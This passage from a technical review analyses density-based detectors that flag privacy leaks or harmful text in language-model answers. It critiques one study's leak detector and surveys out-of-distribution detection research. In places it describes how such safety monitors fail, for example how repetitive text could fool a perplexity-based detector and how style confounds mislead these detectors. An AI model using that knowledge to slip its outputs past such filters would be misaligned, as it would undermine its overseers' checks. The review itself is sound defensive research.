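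The detector may also have relied on signs that a language model wrote the text. Language models wrote all of the unsafe and borderline-safe texts, whereas most of the safe texts in finance and law were forum posts. Phi-3 also wrote roughly a third of the unsafe training texts, so its borderline-safe texts may share habits of phrasing with the unsafe class. A detector that had learned to tell machine-written text from forum posts would do well on the ordinary test and badly on the borderline-safe one, which is what happened. In a deployed assistant, where a language model writes every answer, such a detector would flag a large share of the answers, whether or not they were about a client. Testing the GMM on machine-written answers in a plain textbook style would help to separate the two explanations.

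### Better data or a better estimator?

The repaired detector uses one-class SVMs instead of the original's Gaussian mixtures, and its safe training set now includes 4,000 borderline-safe texts that Mistral wrote. The unsafe training texts are the same.

| AUROC | Medicine | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, ordinary safe text | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.946 |
| Original detector, borderline-safe text | 0.725 | 0.722 | 0.792 |
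| Repaired detector, ordinary safe text | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.971 |
| Repaired detector, borderline-safe text | 0.965 | 0.963 | 0.930 |

The false-positive rates at the default threshold make the improvement look larger than it is. In medicine, the share of borderline-safe texts flagged fell from 86.7% to 2.4%, but the share of leaks caught also fell, from 98.0% to 80.2%. With the threshold set to catch 95% of leaks in both cases, the false-positive rate on borderline-safe texts fell from 77.6% to 22.8%. That is still a big improvement, but the remaining rate would be too high in practice if many of the assistant's answers were borderline-safe. In law, the corresponding rate is still 41.0%.

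For medicine alone, Zafar and colleagues also tested each change separately. These are the AUROCs on borderline-safe text:

| | Without borderline-safe training text | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 0.718 | 0.936 |
| One-class SVMs | 0.898 | 0.958 |

These figures count every text, including those on which the detector would have abstained, so they differ slightly from the ones above. Leaving out abstentions changed the medical AUROCs of the original and repaired detectors by at most 0.01. This eases the worry that the main results look too good because they exclude texts that are probably among the hardest. Counting every text also changed the repaired detector's false-positive rate at the default threshold only a little, from 2.4% to 4.0% in medicine, from 36.0% to 35.1% in finance and from 3.1% to 4.3% in law.

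An AUROC of 0.718 means that the original detector ranked 28.2% of the pairs of one leak and one borderline-safe text in the wrong order. New data alone cut this to 6.4%, the new estimator alone cut it to 10.2%, and both together cut it to about 4.3%. Each change helps less once the other is in place, as one would expect if both fix some of the same errors. Their effects therefore overlap, although Zafar and colleagues call the two changes mutually reinforcing.

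Much of the original failure therefore came from the training data. With better data, the GMM detector reached an AUROC of 0.936, even though it was still a pair of one-class densities. This counts against Zafar and colleagues' claim at one point that the collapse is inherent to such detectors. Elsewhere they blame the synthetic training data rather than any particular estimator. That explanation fits the results better but understates the estimator's role, since replacing the mixtures raised the AUROC by 0.18 even with the original data.

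The second gain, from replacing the mixtures with SVMs, depends on how each estimator extrapolates, because without borderline-safe training text, neither the safe nor the unsafe collection contains anything quite like the test texts. On ordinary text the two estimators were nearly tied, at 0.993 and 0.996, so the mixtures' problem was mainly how they scored unfamiliar text. The switch may also have changed the input, because Zafar and colleagues describe the PCA compression to 512 dimensions only for the mixtures. If the SVMs used the full vectors, some of their advantage could come from directions that PCA discarded.

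Zafar and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors reflect a limit of density methods, but the ablation can't show whether this is true because it leaves out the supervised classifier and the language-model judge that the team also tested.

### Why the mixtures misjudge text between clusters

A Gaussian's log-density falls with the square of the distance from its centre, so a mixture gives very low scores to text between its clusters, even if the text is safe. Zafar and colleagues describe the safe score as saturating there. The density is practically zero, so the detector has to compare two tiny numbers.

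A rough calculation shows how badly this can go in 512 dimensions. Suppose that all the clusters have the same spread and weight, and that a typical training text lies about one standard deviation from the centre of its cluster along each coordinate. A borderline-safe text lies 1.50 standard deviations per coordinate from the nearest safe cluster and 1.45 from the nearest unsafe one. It fits both models badly, and almost equally badly. The difference in log-density is

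$$\delta = \frac{512}{2}\left(1.50^2 - 1.45^2\right) \approx 38$$

so the detector treats the text as more than $10^{16}$ times as likely under the unsafe model. An error of a few per cent in the estimated spread of a cluster could produce that difference or reverse it.

One-class SVM scores stay within a narrow range. The SVM builds them from Gaussian bumps, which are wide because the study sets their width from the median distance between training texts. Bumps from two clusters both cover the text between them, so its score drops only moderately. Zafar and colleagues attribute the SVM's advantage to scores that change linearly with distance outside the boundary. With a Gaussian kernel, however, the score levels off far from the training data, so the limited range seems a better explanation.

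The abstention rates mostly support the idea that the mixtures had trouble with unfamiliar text. The GMM detector abstained on 31.6% of borderline-safe texts in medicine and 27.5% in finance, compared with 10.7% and 3.5% for the repaired detector. Abstentions also create work for the operator, because a person has to read each of those answers.

Law doesn't fit the pattern. The GMM detector abstained on only 4.6% of borderline-safe legal texts but flagged 78.3% of the rest. Nearly all of the borderline-safe texts therefore had high enough density under at least one of the two models, presumably the unsafe one. A style confound would produce this result even if neither model estimated density poorly in its tails.

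### A generator that the detector had not seen

A detector trained on text from three language models might learn their phrasing instead of the leak. To check, Zafar and colleagues had a fourth model, Yi-1.5-9B, write 2,000 unsafe texts per domain and kept them out of training. The repaired detector separated these from ordinary safe text with an AUROC of 0.997 in medicine, 0.997 in finance and 0.958 in law, close to its results on text from the original three models.

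These results suggest that detection does not depend on the particular habits of those three models, but they are weak evidence about the style confound. In medicine, the original GMM detector scored 0.994 on the same test, even though its AUROC on borderline-safe text was 0.718. Yi's unsafe texts share the other models' client-focused style because Yi received the same kind of instructions, and they too were written by a language model. A detector that relied on either feature would pass the test.

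The default threshold worked less well for Yi in law, where the repaired detector caught 51% of its leaks, compared with an average of 72% for the three familiar generators. The detector still ranked Yi's answers well (AUROC 0.958), so a different threshold would catch more of the leaks. But an operator who chose the threshold using one model's answers and then switched to another model might not notice the drop.

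### The false alarms in finance

At the default threshold of zero, the repaired detector flagged 36.0% of borderline-safe texts in finance, 2.4% in medicine and 3.1% in law. Part of this gap comes from the threshold. Zero is an arbitrary cutoff for the difference between two separately trained SVM scores, and it also catches a much larger share of leaks in finance than in medicine or law.

| Repaired detector | Medicine | Finance | Law |
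|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks caught at the default threshold | 80.2% | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| Borderline-safe texts flagged at the default threshold | 2.4% | 36.0% | 3.1% |
| Flagged when the threshold catches 90% of leaks | 9.0% | 11.2% | 22.4% |
| Flagged when the threshold catches 95% of leaks | 22.8% | 21.8% | 41.0% |

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge this effect but argue that a real gap remains when the detector catches the same share of leaks in each domain. They attribute the gap to legitimate figures in financial text, such as income bands and contribution limits, which can resemble a client's details. But their matched results show almost no such gap. Finance is 2.2 percentage points worse than medicine at a 90% true-positive rate and 1 point better at 95%. Law is the worst domain at both rates.

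At equal true-positive rates, law has about twice as many false alarms as finance. This also undermines their conclusion that reliance on a single forum cannot by itself explain the errors in finance. They based that conclusion on law, which relies on one forum almost as heavily as finance does but had few false alarms at the default threshold.

The subtype results give some support to the explanation based on figures. In finance, the repaired detector flagged 49.3% of the general advice and 47.7% of the population statements, both of which are likely to contain amounts or ranges, but only 18.1% of the sympathetic replies. Removing the numbers from those texts and scoring them again would test the explanation directly.

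### Leaks or personal details?

Any dual-density detector needs unsafe texts, but the repaired detector depends on further knowledge of the harm. Its 4,000 additional safe texts are hard negatives, examples chosen because the detector is likely to get them wrong. Creating them required knowing what the unsafe class looked like and which of its features were irrelevant. The recovery is therefore poor evidence that a detector could work by learning only from ordinary safe text.

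The hard negatives used in training also resemble the test set. Mistral generated the training set and Phi-3 the test set, which guards against memorising one model's phrasing, but both sets contain the same five subtypes and follow the same rules. The 0.958 in medicine shows that the detector can handle new examples of the kinds of safe text it trained on, but it might do worse on a sixth kind. The SVM's 0.898 without hard negatives is better evidence of how well detection extends to new kinds of safe text, and training on four subtypes and testing on the fifth would be a better test still.

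A deeper problem is that the labels count a text as unsafe if it contains at least two quasi-identifiers, and two often don't identify anyone. After the automatic checks, about 53% of the unsafe texts contained exactly two. In the made-up city above, knowing that someone is a litigator who lives there leaves 1,000 candidates. Rocher and colleagues likewise caution that a match based on a few attributes may be wrong, although the chance that it is correct rises quickly as more attributes become available.

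The borderline-safe texts may contain at most one quasi-identifier. The test therefore compares texts with two to four personal details against texts with one or none, so a detector could pass it by responding to the number of details. To show that the detector recognises identifying combinations, the test would need safe and unsafe answers with the same number of details, where only the unsafe combinations are rare enough to single someone out. For example, a safe answer could describe a married teacher in a large city, and an unsafe one a married beekeeper in a small village.

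Other benchmarks come closer to this. *RAT-Bench* (2026), which tests tools for anonymising text, uses only US census survey records for which a match on five indirect identifiers would have an estimated chance above 90% of finding the right person. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) covers a related harm, in which several details together reveal a private attribute such as a health condition. A language model acts as the attacker and tries to infer the attribute from each detail alone, then from all of them together. A group of details qualifies only if each one is weak evidence and the group is strong evidence. Every message also contains two to four distractors, which look private but reveal nothing true about the sender, so a detector that flags anything personal will flag them too.

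Zafar and colleagues used no leaks from a real assistant with access to real files for training or testing. They also did not check whether the synthetic answers were medically, financially or legally plausible. Real examples would make a better test, but they are hard to find even outside confidential records. The 5,000 messages in *QuasiLeak-Bench* are also synthetic, partly because only 20 of the 104 candidate groups of revealing details found in 700 naturally written documents passed the quality check.

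## How well do density-based detectors recognise unfamiliar images and text?

Density-based detectors are good at recognising inputs from a different source or in a different style, but much worse at recognising inputs that differ only in meaning. Some density models even rate unfamiliar images as more typical than familiar ones. Most of the evidence comes from research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection between 2018 and 2023 that did not involve harmful text. But a filter that treats harm as a departure from safe text is an OOD detector, so it can fail in the same ways.

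In these studies, AUROC measures how well a detector separates unfamiliar items from familiar ones, rather than harmful items from safe ones. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank familiar items as more unusual than unfamiliar ones.

### House numbers that scored as more typical than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained density models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things like trucks, dogs and horses. They then scored photographs of house numbers from a collection called SVHN. Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible neural network $f$ that maps each image $x$ to a vector with a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian with density $p_z$. It gives an exact density through the same change-of-coordinates rule that Le Lan and Dinh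 use, here in logarithms:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det J_f(x)\right|$$

The results below are in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means the model assigns the images a higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues ran the same test with FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
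|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, so a gap of about 1.07 bits per number adds up to roughly 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical house-number image about $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical new image from CIFAR-10, its training dataset.

A PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs images, showed the same effect as Glow. So did a flow trained on photographs of celebrities. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models changed almost nothing. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods, so the effect ran in only one direction. Images of a single colour received the highest likelihoods of all.

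The Jacobian term in the formula does not fully explain why the house numbers receive higher likelihoods. It accounted for their advantage in the original Glow, but Nalisnick and colleagues also built a version in which that term is the same for every image, and the house numbers still received higher likelihoods.

They traced the effect in that version to variance. Suppose that the training images and the unfamiliar images have the same mean, and approximate the log-density around that mean by a quadratic. The difference in average log-likelihood is then

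$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left\{H\,(\Sigma_{\text{new}} - \Sigma_{\text{train}})\right\}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p$ at the mean and the two $\Sigma$s are covariance matrices. In this version of Glow the density curves downwards around the mean, so images with less variance get higher likelihoods. SVHN has nearly the same mean as CIFAR-10, and its variance is between 11% and 21% lower in the three colour channels. As predicted, moving every pixel closer to mid-grey raised the likelihood of both sets of images.

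The idealised Gaussian model from earlier shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose familiar items follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, and unfamiliar ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.9 on every coordinate, which lowers the variance by 19%. The squared distance from the mean averages 3,072 for familiar items, with a standard deviation of 78, and 2,488 for unfamiliar ones. Nearly every unfamiliar item is therefore closer to the mean than nearly every familiar one and receives a higher density, so the density score has an AUROC of almost zero even when it uses the exact density of familiar items.

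### Why simple images get high likelihoods

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, proposed that likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is, so it should rise as an image becomes simpler, whatever the image shows. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was one flat colour, and the likelihood rose throughout. They also measured complexity as the size of the image file after lossless compression. Across all their datasets, the correlation between this size and the likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 was below −0.9. File size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the models did.

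Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, in the same units:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A compressor implicitly assigns each image a probability of $2^{-L(x)}$, so $S$ is the log-likelihood ratio between a general-purpose image model and the trained model. The table shows AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, before and after the correction.

| Unfamiliar images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
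|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| Celebrity faces (CelebA) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| Other everyday categories (CIFAR-100) | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |

The correction fixes the glaring failures almost completely, but it helps much less with CIFAR-100, whose images look like those in CIFAR-10 and differ mainly in what they show. Even the score of 0.736 overstates how well the detector recognises unfamiliar images, because Serrà and colleagues compared each set with the model's training images. On that comparison, new CIFAR-10 images scored 0.618, even though they are the kind of image the model was trained on.

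In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined how a flow's layers cause this failure. Each layer of the flows they studied leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to predict the rest, and the likelihood is high when those predictions are accurate. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any natural image, so a layer can predict well without information about what the image shows. A network trained only on images of clothing accurately filled in the missing pixels of handwritten digits.

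If this account is right, changing the network or its input should improve detection. Kirichenko and colleagues found that detection improved when they limited the capacity of the networks inside the flow's layers, and when they trained flows on features that already encoded an image's content instead of on pixels. They also showed that a flow was able to tell two datasets apart when they explicitly trained it to give one high likelihood and the other low likelihood. Ordinary training on one dataset did not reward the flow for making that distinction.

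Alternatively, the density estimates may be wrong. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives an example in which the best-fitting bell curve peaks at zero, a value highly atypical of the real data. This happens whenever the training data form two clusters and the model has only one peak to cover both. *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) adds that many different densities fit the same training data about equally well, so a single fitted model is unreliable far from that data. On this view, better density models should remove the problem, and disagreement between several models should reveal unfamiliar inputs.

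Neither prediction has done especially well. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested a score that penalises disagreement among five models, and it had an AUROC of only 0.221 at distinguishing images of digits from images of clothing. This result doesn't rule out estimation error, since all five models might make the same mistake.

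*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) proposes an explanation for why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers despite assigning them high density. Probability is density multiplied by volume, and the paper argues that simple images occupy very little volume because they have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that they can vary in few independent ways. In 3,072 dimensions, a region 2.1 times narrower in every direction has about $2^{3300}$ times less volume, enough to cancel the density advantage that Glow gave to house numbers. The proposed detector therefore uses separate thresholds for likelihood and estimated intrinsic dimension, and it clearly outperformed likelihood alone.

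These explanations mostly overlap. An image with large areas of flat colour has low variance, compresses well, is easy to predict from neighbouring pixels and has few ways to vary. The disagreement is over whether a perfect density model would have the same problem. In the Gaussian example above it would, and Le Lan and Dinh show that even perfect densities don't guarantee reliable detection in general. But no one knows the true density of natural images, so the experiments can't show how much of the failure on house numbers comes from estimation error.

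### Dividing out the background

Ren and colleagues treat an input as a mixture of two components. The background is whatever many kinds of input have in common, such as the black area around a digit, and the semantic component is what makes the familiar data distinctive. If the two are independent, the likelihood is a product:

$$p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$$

A large background can dominate an image's likelihood. In one model of clothing images, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the proportion of black pixels.

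To remove the background, they train two models with the same architecture. The main model trains on the ordinary data. The background model trains on a damaged copy in which each pixel or letter has some chance, usually between 10% and 20%, of changing to a random alternative. The damage destroys most of the distinctive structure but leaves the general statistics roughly intact. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods:

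$$\text{LLR}(x) = \log p_{\text{main}}(x) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x) \approx \log p_{\text{main}}(x_S) - \log p_{\text{background}}(x_S)$$

The approximation holds if both models predict the background equally well, so that it cancels. A low value marks the input as unfamiliar.

A made-up example shows how this reverses the ranking. Suppose the main model gives a picture of a shirt a log-likelihood of −200 for the background and −1,500 for the shirt, or −1,700 in total. A picture of a digit is simpler, so it gets −250 for the background and −600 for the digit. Its total of −850 makes it look more typical than the shirt. The background model gives the same values for both backgrounds, and the same −600 for the digit, because neither model has trained on digits. But it predicts the shirt less well than the main model does, and gives it −1,900. The log-ratio is then 400 for the shirt and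 0 for the digit. Ren and colleagues found much the same pattern, with ratios close to zero for digits and mostly positive for clothing.

They also tested whether the method could recognise short DNA sequences from bacteria discovered after the training set's cut-off date. In DNA, the background includes the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely between bacteria and strongly affects the likelihood.

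| AUROC | Likelihood | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Digits against clothing | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| House numbers against CIFAR-10 | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| New bacteria against known bacteria | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The smaller gain on bacteria is probably the better guide to how much detection would improve on harmful text. The new bacteria belong to the same family tree as the known ones, and those more closely related to the known ones were harder to detect. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on a classifier's features, had an AUROC of 0.942 for distinguishing digits from clothing but only 0.525 for distinguishing new bacteria from known ones.

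The method needs some outside knowledge. Ren and colleagues chose the amount of damage using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between the training and test periods, although they report that simulated examples can also work. More fundamentally, the damage has to affect the right part of the input. In the Gaussian model with a harmful shift of 3 on one coordinate, suppose the background model is more spread out than safe text on that coordinate and matches it on every other. The ratio then depends only on the size of that coordinate, and the AUROC is 0.97 in any number of dimensions, compared with 0.53 for the safe density alone in 3,072 dimensions. Building this background model requires no harmful examples, but someone has to know which coordinate to spread out.

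For text, an obvious choice is to use a language model before fine-tuning as the background model and the fine-tuned version as the main model. Ganguly and colleagues object that running two models takes a lot of compute and that the method assumes the original model covers every kind of anomaly. The method also seems ill-suited to detecting the law firm's leaks. Fine-tuning on safe legal answers would raise the likelihood of legal vocabulary and reasoning, which are also common in answers that leak a client's identity.

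### Flagging inputs that are too typical

If unfamiliar images can have unusually high likelihoods, a detector could flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. This is the idea behind the test in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It takes a batch of $M$ inputs and flags the whole batch if

$$\left|\,-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(x_m) - \hat{H}\,\right| > \epsilon$$

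where $\hat{H}$ estimates the average of $-\log p$ for familiar data, and $\epsilon$ sets how large a difference the test tolerates. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where likelihood alone had failed. In the Gaussian example with a standard deviation of 0.9, it would work almost perfectly even on single items, because the average unfamiliar item lies more than seven standard deviations below the familiar average.

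Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the test can't detect unfamiliar data if the model gives it the same distribution of likelihoods as familiar data. The small harmful shift in the Gaussian model comes close to this case, because in 3,072 dimensions it raises the average squared distance by only 9, while the standard deviation is 78. With a batch of 1,000 texts, the standard deviation of the average falls to about 2.5 and the shift becomes easy to detect, but only if every text in the batch is harmful. Kirichenko and colleagues consider such uniform batches unrealistic in most applications, and a filter has to judge each answer separately anyway.

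### Style and meaning in text

Density methods have a similar weakness on text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which a text can be unfamiliar. For a classification task, such as deciding whether a review is positive, it divides a text's features into semantic features, which help to predict the label, and background features, which don't. A background shift changes the domain or style, as when a model trained on film reviews receives book reviews. A semantic shift changes the semantic features, usually because a new class appears.

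They compared two scores. One was the perplexity of a GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on the familiar texts. The other was the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier that they had fine-tuned on the familiar task, with low confidence as the sign of an unfamiliar text. This classifier learns to sort familiar texts into their own classes, such as news topics, and never trains on unfamiliar ones, so it isn't a discriminative classifier of the kind that separates safe from harmful text. If background and semantic features are independent, its prediction depends only on the semantic ones:

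$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_b \mid y)\,p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

Here $y$ is the label, $\phi_s$ the semantic features and $\phi_b$ the background features. The factor $p(\phi_b \mid y)$ is the same for every label, so it drops out. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on everything in the text, including the background features.

The results mostly fit this account. Perplexity did better than classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 background pairs, with an average AUROC of 0.88 against 0.67. Confidence did better on both main semantic pairs. The table gives examples, including some from deliberately difficult test sets. Its last column shows results for a simple classifier that Arora and colleagues trained on word counts from both familiar and unfamiliar texts.

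| Familiar text | Unfamiliar text | Shift | Perplexity | Classifier confidence | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | Background | 0.979 | 0.662 | 1.000 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Business reviews (Yelp) | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 | 1.000 |
| News on the five commonest topics | News on 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
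| Wikipedia texts from four classes | Wikipedia texts from ten others | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | The same kind of review, edited to reverse its verdict | Semantic | 0.535 | 0.637 | 0.775 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs with "and true is true" added five times | Background | 0.196 | 0.516 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Pairs that differ by an antonym | Semantic | 0.045 | 0.553 | 0.973 |

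The edited reviews are the closest match to the law firm's problem. Annotators reversed each review's verdict with as few changes as they could, so the style stayed almost the same. Perplexity barely beat chance. The classifier trained on both kinds did better but was still far from perfect, perhaps because word counts capture little of what a small edit does to a sentence. That classifier also did worse than classifier confidence on the news topics, so its performance isn't an upper limit.

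The last two rows show the same failure in text as the house numbers showed in images. Repetition makes the next word easy to predict, so a language model gives repetitive text a high likelihood even when it hasn't trained on anything similar. Sentence pairs that differ by an antonym are repetitive because the second sentence copies most of the first. Arora and colleagues warn that someone could use repetition to attack a detector based on perplexity. The word-count classifier did well on both sets, but its task was unusually easy because it had trained on examples of the exact texts it had to find.

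Sensitivity to background would also cause false alarms in a filter. The classifier trained on SST-2 film reviews was 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews, slightly better than on its own test set, yet perplexity still separated the Yelp reviews from the film reviews with an AUROC of 0.987.

Whether a feature counts as background depends on the label. A reviewer's home town is background for a sentiment classifier, but it may be part of the leak a privacy filter is meant to detect.

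### Pretrained features without fine-tuning

Embeddings from a pretrained model looked like a way to avoid these problems. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) embedded the familiar texts with a pretrained RoBERTa model, without fine-tuning it, and scored new texts by their distance from the familiar ones. They used both the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to a nearby familiar text. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the same model to classify the familiar texts, which had been the usual practice.

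With newsgroup posts as the familiar texts, the pretrained model distinguished them from seven other datasets with AUROCs between 0.988 and 1.000 before fine-tuning, and did worse afterwards. Uppaal and colleagues explain that pretraining puts each domain in its own cluster. Fine-tuning then splits the familiar cluster into one per class, and unfamiliar texts can end up in the gaps between them.

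They describe all seven pairs as semantic shifts, but the pairs also differ in domain. The unfamiliar datasets include film reviews, image captions and short requests to a digital assistant, none of which resembles newsgroup posts in source, length or format. A detector could separate them from the newsgroup posts without representing what any text means. Uppaal and colleagues were aware of this and ran one test within a single domain, using news items on some topics as familiar and those on other topics as unfamiliar. The figures are AUROCs, and "fine-tuned" means trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

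| Familiar and unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis, pretrained | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbour, pretrained | Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, sentence pairs (RTE) | 1.000 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.922 |
| Long film reviews, short film reviews | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.967 | 0.865 |
| News topics, other news topics | 0.550 | 0.877 | 0.816 | 0.925 |

Within one domain, the ranking reversed. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar texts, the Mahalanobis distance on pretrained features caught only 6% of the unfamiliar news items. After fine-tuning, it caught 53%. Uppaal and colleagues report the share of unfamiliar texts accepted at this threshold as FPR95, which treats familiar texts as the positive class, the reverse of the definition used for harmful text.

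The result of 0.550 is close to the 0.56 that the Gaussian model gives for a small shift in 1,000 dimensions, though this may be a coincidence. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.816 with the same pretrained model. The Mahalanobis distance didn't use all the information about topic in the embeddings, so part of the failure came from the choice of score.

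Fine-tuning added labels, which taught the model to separate news topics. This helped it detect the unfamiliar texts because they differed in topic, even though the training included no unfamiliar examples. Labelling the law firm's safe answers by area of law would probably not help in the same way, because telling custody cases from tax cases does not require representing whether a client is identifiable.

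This comparison uses only one pair of datasets. For that pair, the published table gives identical figures for two of the three fine-tuning methods, to three decimal places on all eight measures, which may be a copying error. But the third method's results are similar, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the duplicated figures. Arora and colleagues also found news topics difficult, with an AUROC of 0.602 for perplexity, although they divided the topics differently.

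### Recent results on prompts and responses

Researchers still distinguish changes of style from changes of meaning. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for instance, separates covariate shift, which includes changes of background, from semantic shift, the appearance of new classes. It argues that shifts within each type also differ in the risks they pose and the responses they need.

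Recent work on language-model safety supports the finding that pretrained embeddings separate domains well. Ganguly and colleagues compared 10,000 safe texts from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, with 2,000 toxic ones. The Mahalanobis distance separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.944, compared with 0.733 for the Euclidean distance. This gap suggests that much of the difference between the safe and toxic texts lay in directions where safe text varies little, which the Mahalanobis distance amplifies. But the toxic texts came from a different source, so the test doesn't show how much of that difference was due to toxicity.

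The same question arises for dual-density detectors such as the one in *PROOD* (Tint, 2025). A language model writes 200 prompts that match a description such as "harmful or illegal" and 200 that don't, then generates a response to each. The detector embeds each prompt and its response, fits one Gaussian to each group and scores new pairs by the likelihood ratio. To limit the number of parameters, it ignores all correlations except those between matching coordinates of the prompt and response embeddings.

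PROOD's AUROC was 0.979 on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 0.991 on questions that a model can't answer without outside tools, such as what the weather in Berlin is now. In both tests, the ordinary prompts came from a separate dataset, SelfInstruct, so differences in how the datasets were written could account for some of PROOD's success, just as differences in domain did in most of Uppaal and colleagues' tests.

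Tint also used OR-Bench, which comes closer to holding subject and style constant. It contains toxic prompts and safe ones that touch on the same sensitive topics, such as a request to analyse stereotypes about Polish people in order to correct them. PROOD reached an average F1 score of 0.927, where F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic prompts caught. GPT-4 scored 0.911, and a simpler method based on the cosine distance between embeddings scored 0.744. The result is encouraging for density methods that have examples of both classes. It is weaker evidence that they can recognise toxic prompts from the prompt alone, because PROOD also uses the model's response, and a refusal would be an easy clue that the prompt was toxic.

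## How much do examples of the other class help?

A few examples from outside the safe class can greatly improve a detector if they differ from safe text in some of the same ways as harmful text. If they differ in unrelated ways, the detector learns those differences instead. Training on safe text alone doesn't avoid this problem, because thresholding a density implicitly compares safe text with some other distribution.

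### Density thresholds as classifiers

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) defines anomalies by comparing two densities. Let $p_s(z)$ be the density of safe text and $r(z)$ the density of a reference distribution that the designer chooses. A text is anomalous if $p_s(z)/r(z)$ is at or below a cut-off $c$. Ordinary density scoring is the special case in which $r$ is uniform.

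Now turn this into a classification problem. Take a share $1/(1+c)$ of the examples from safe text and the remaining $c/(1+c)$ from the reference, and label each example with its source. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an example at $z$ came from safe text is

$$P(\text{safe} \mid z) = \frac{p_s(z)}{p_s(z) + c\,r(z)}$$

The probability that a mixed example $z$ came from the safe texts exceeds one half exactly when $p_s(z)/r(z)$ exceeds $c$. The best possible classifier for the mixed examples therefore flags the same texts as the density threshold. With $c = 0.1$, the mixture has ten safe texts for every reference text, and the classifier flags a text if its safe density is at most a tenth of its reference density. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that a classifier's error on this problem approaches the lowest possible error if and only if the region it marks as normal approaches the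 correct one.

The choice of reference data is part of the definition of an anomaly. If the law firm trains a classifier to separate its safe answers from general web pages, the classifier will learn that legal vocabulary is a sign of safety and will let a leak through. If the firm keeps the same safe answers but uses confidential case notes as the reference, the classifier will flag most leaks, and probably many anonymised case discussions too.

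Steinwart and colleagues use the term hidden classification problems for cases in which true labels exist but the designer can't see them and has to guess a reference. They warn that a wrong guess limits how well the detector can do on those labels, even if it solves the problem defined by the guess almost perfectly. They also object to the common practice of judging anomaly detectors by their errors on such labels, because those errors depend on the quality of both the detector and the guess.

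Their analysis also gives a reference that needs no guessing. If a share $\pi$ of the assistant's live answers are harmful, the density of live answers divided by that of vetted safe answers is

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,p_s(z) + \pi\,p_u(z)}{p_s(z)} = 1 - \pi + \pi\,\frac{p_u(z)}{p_s(z)}$$

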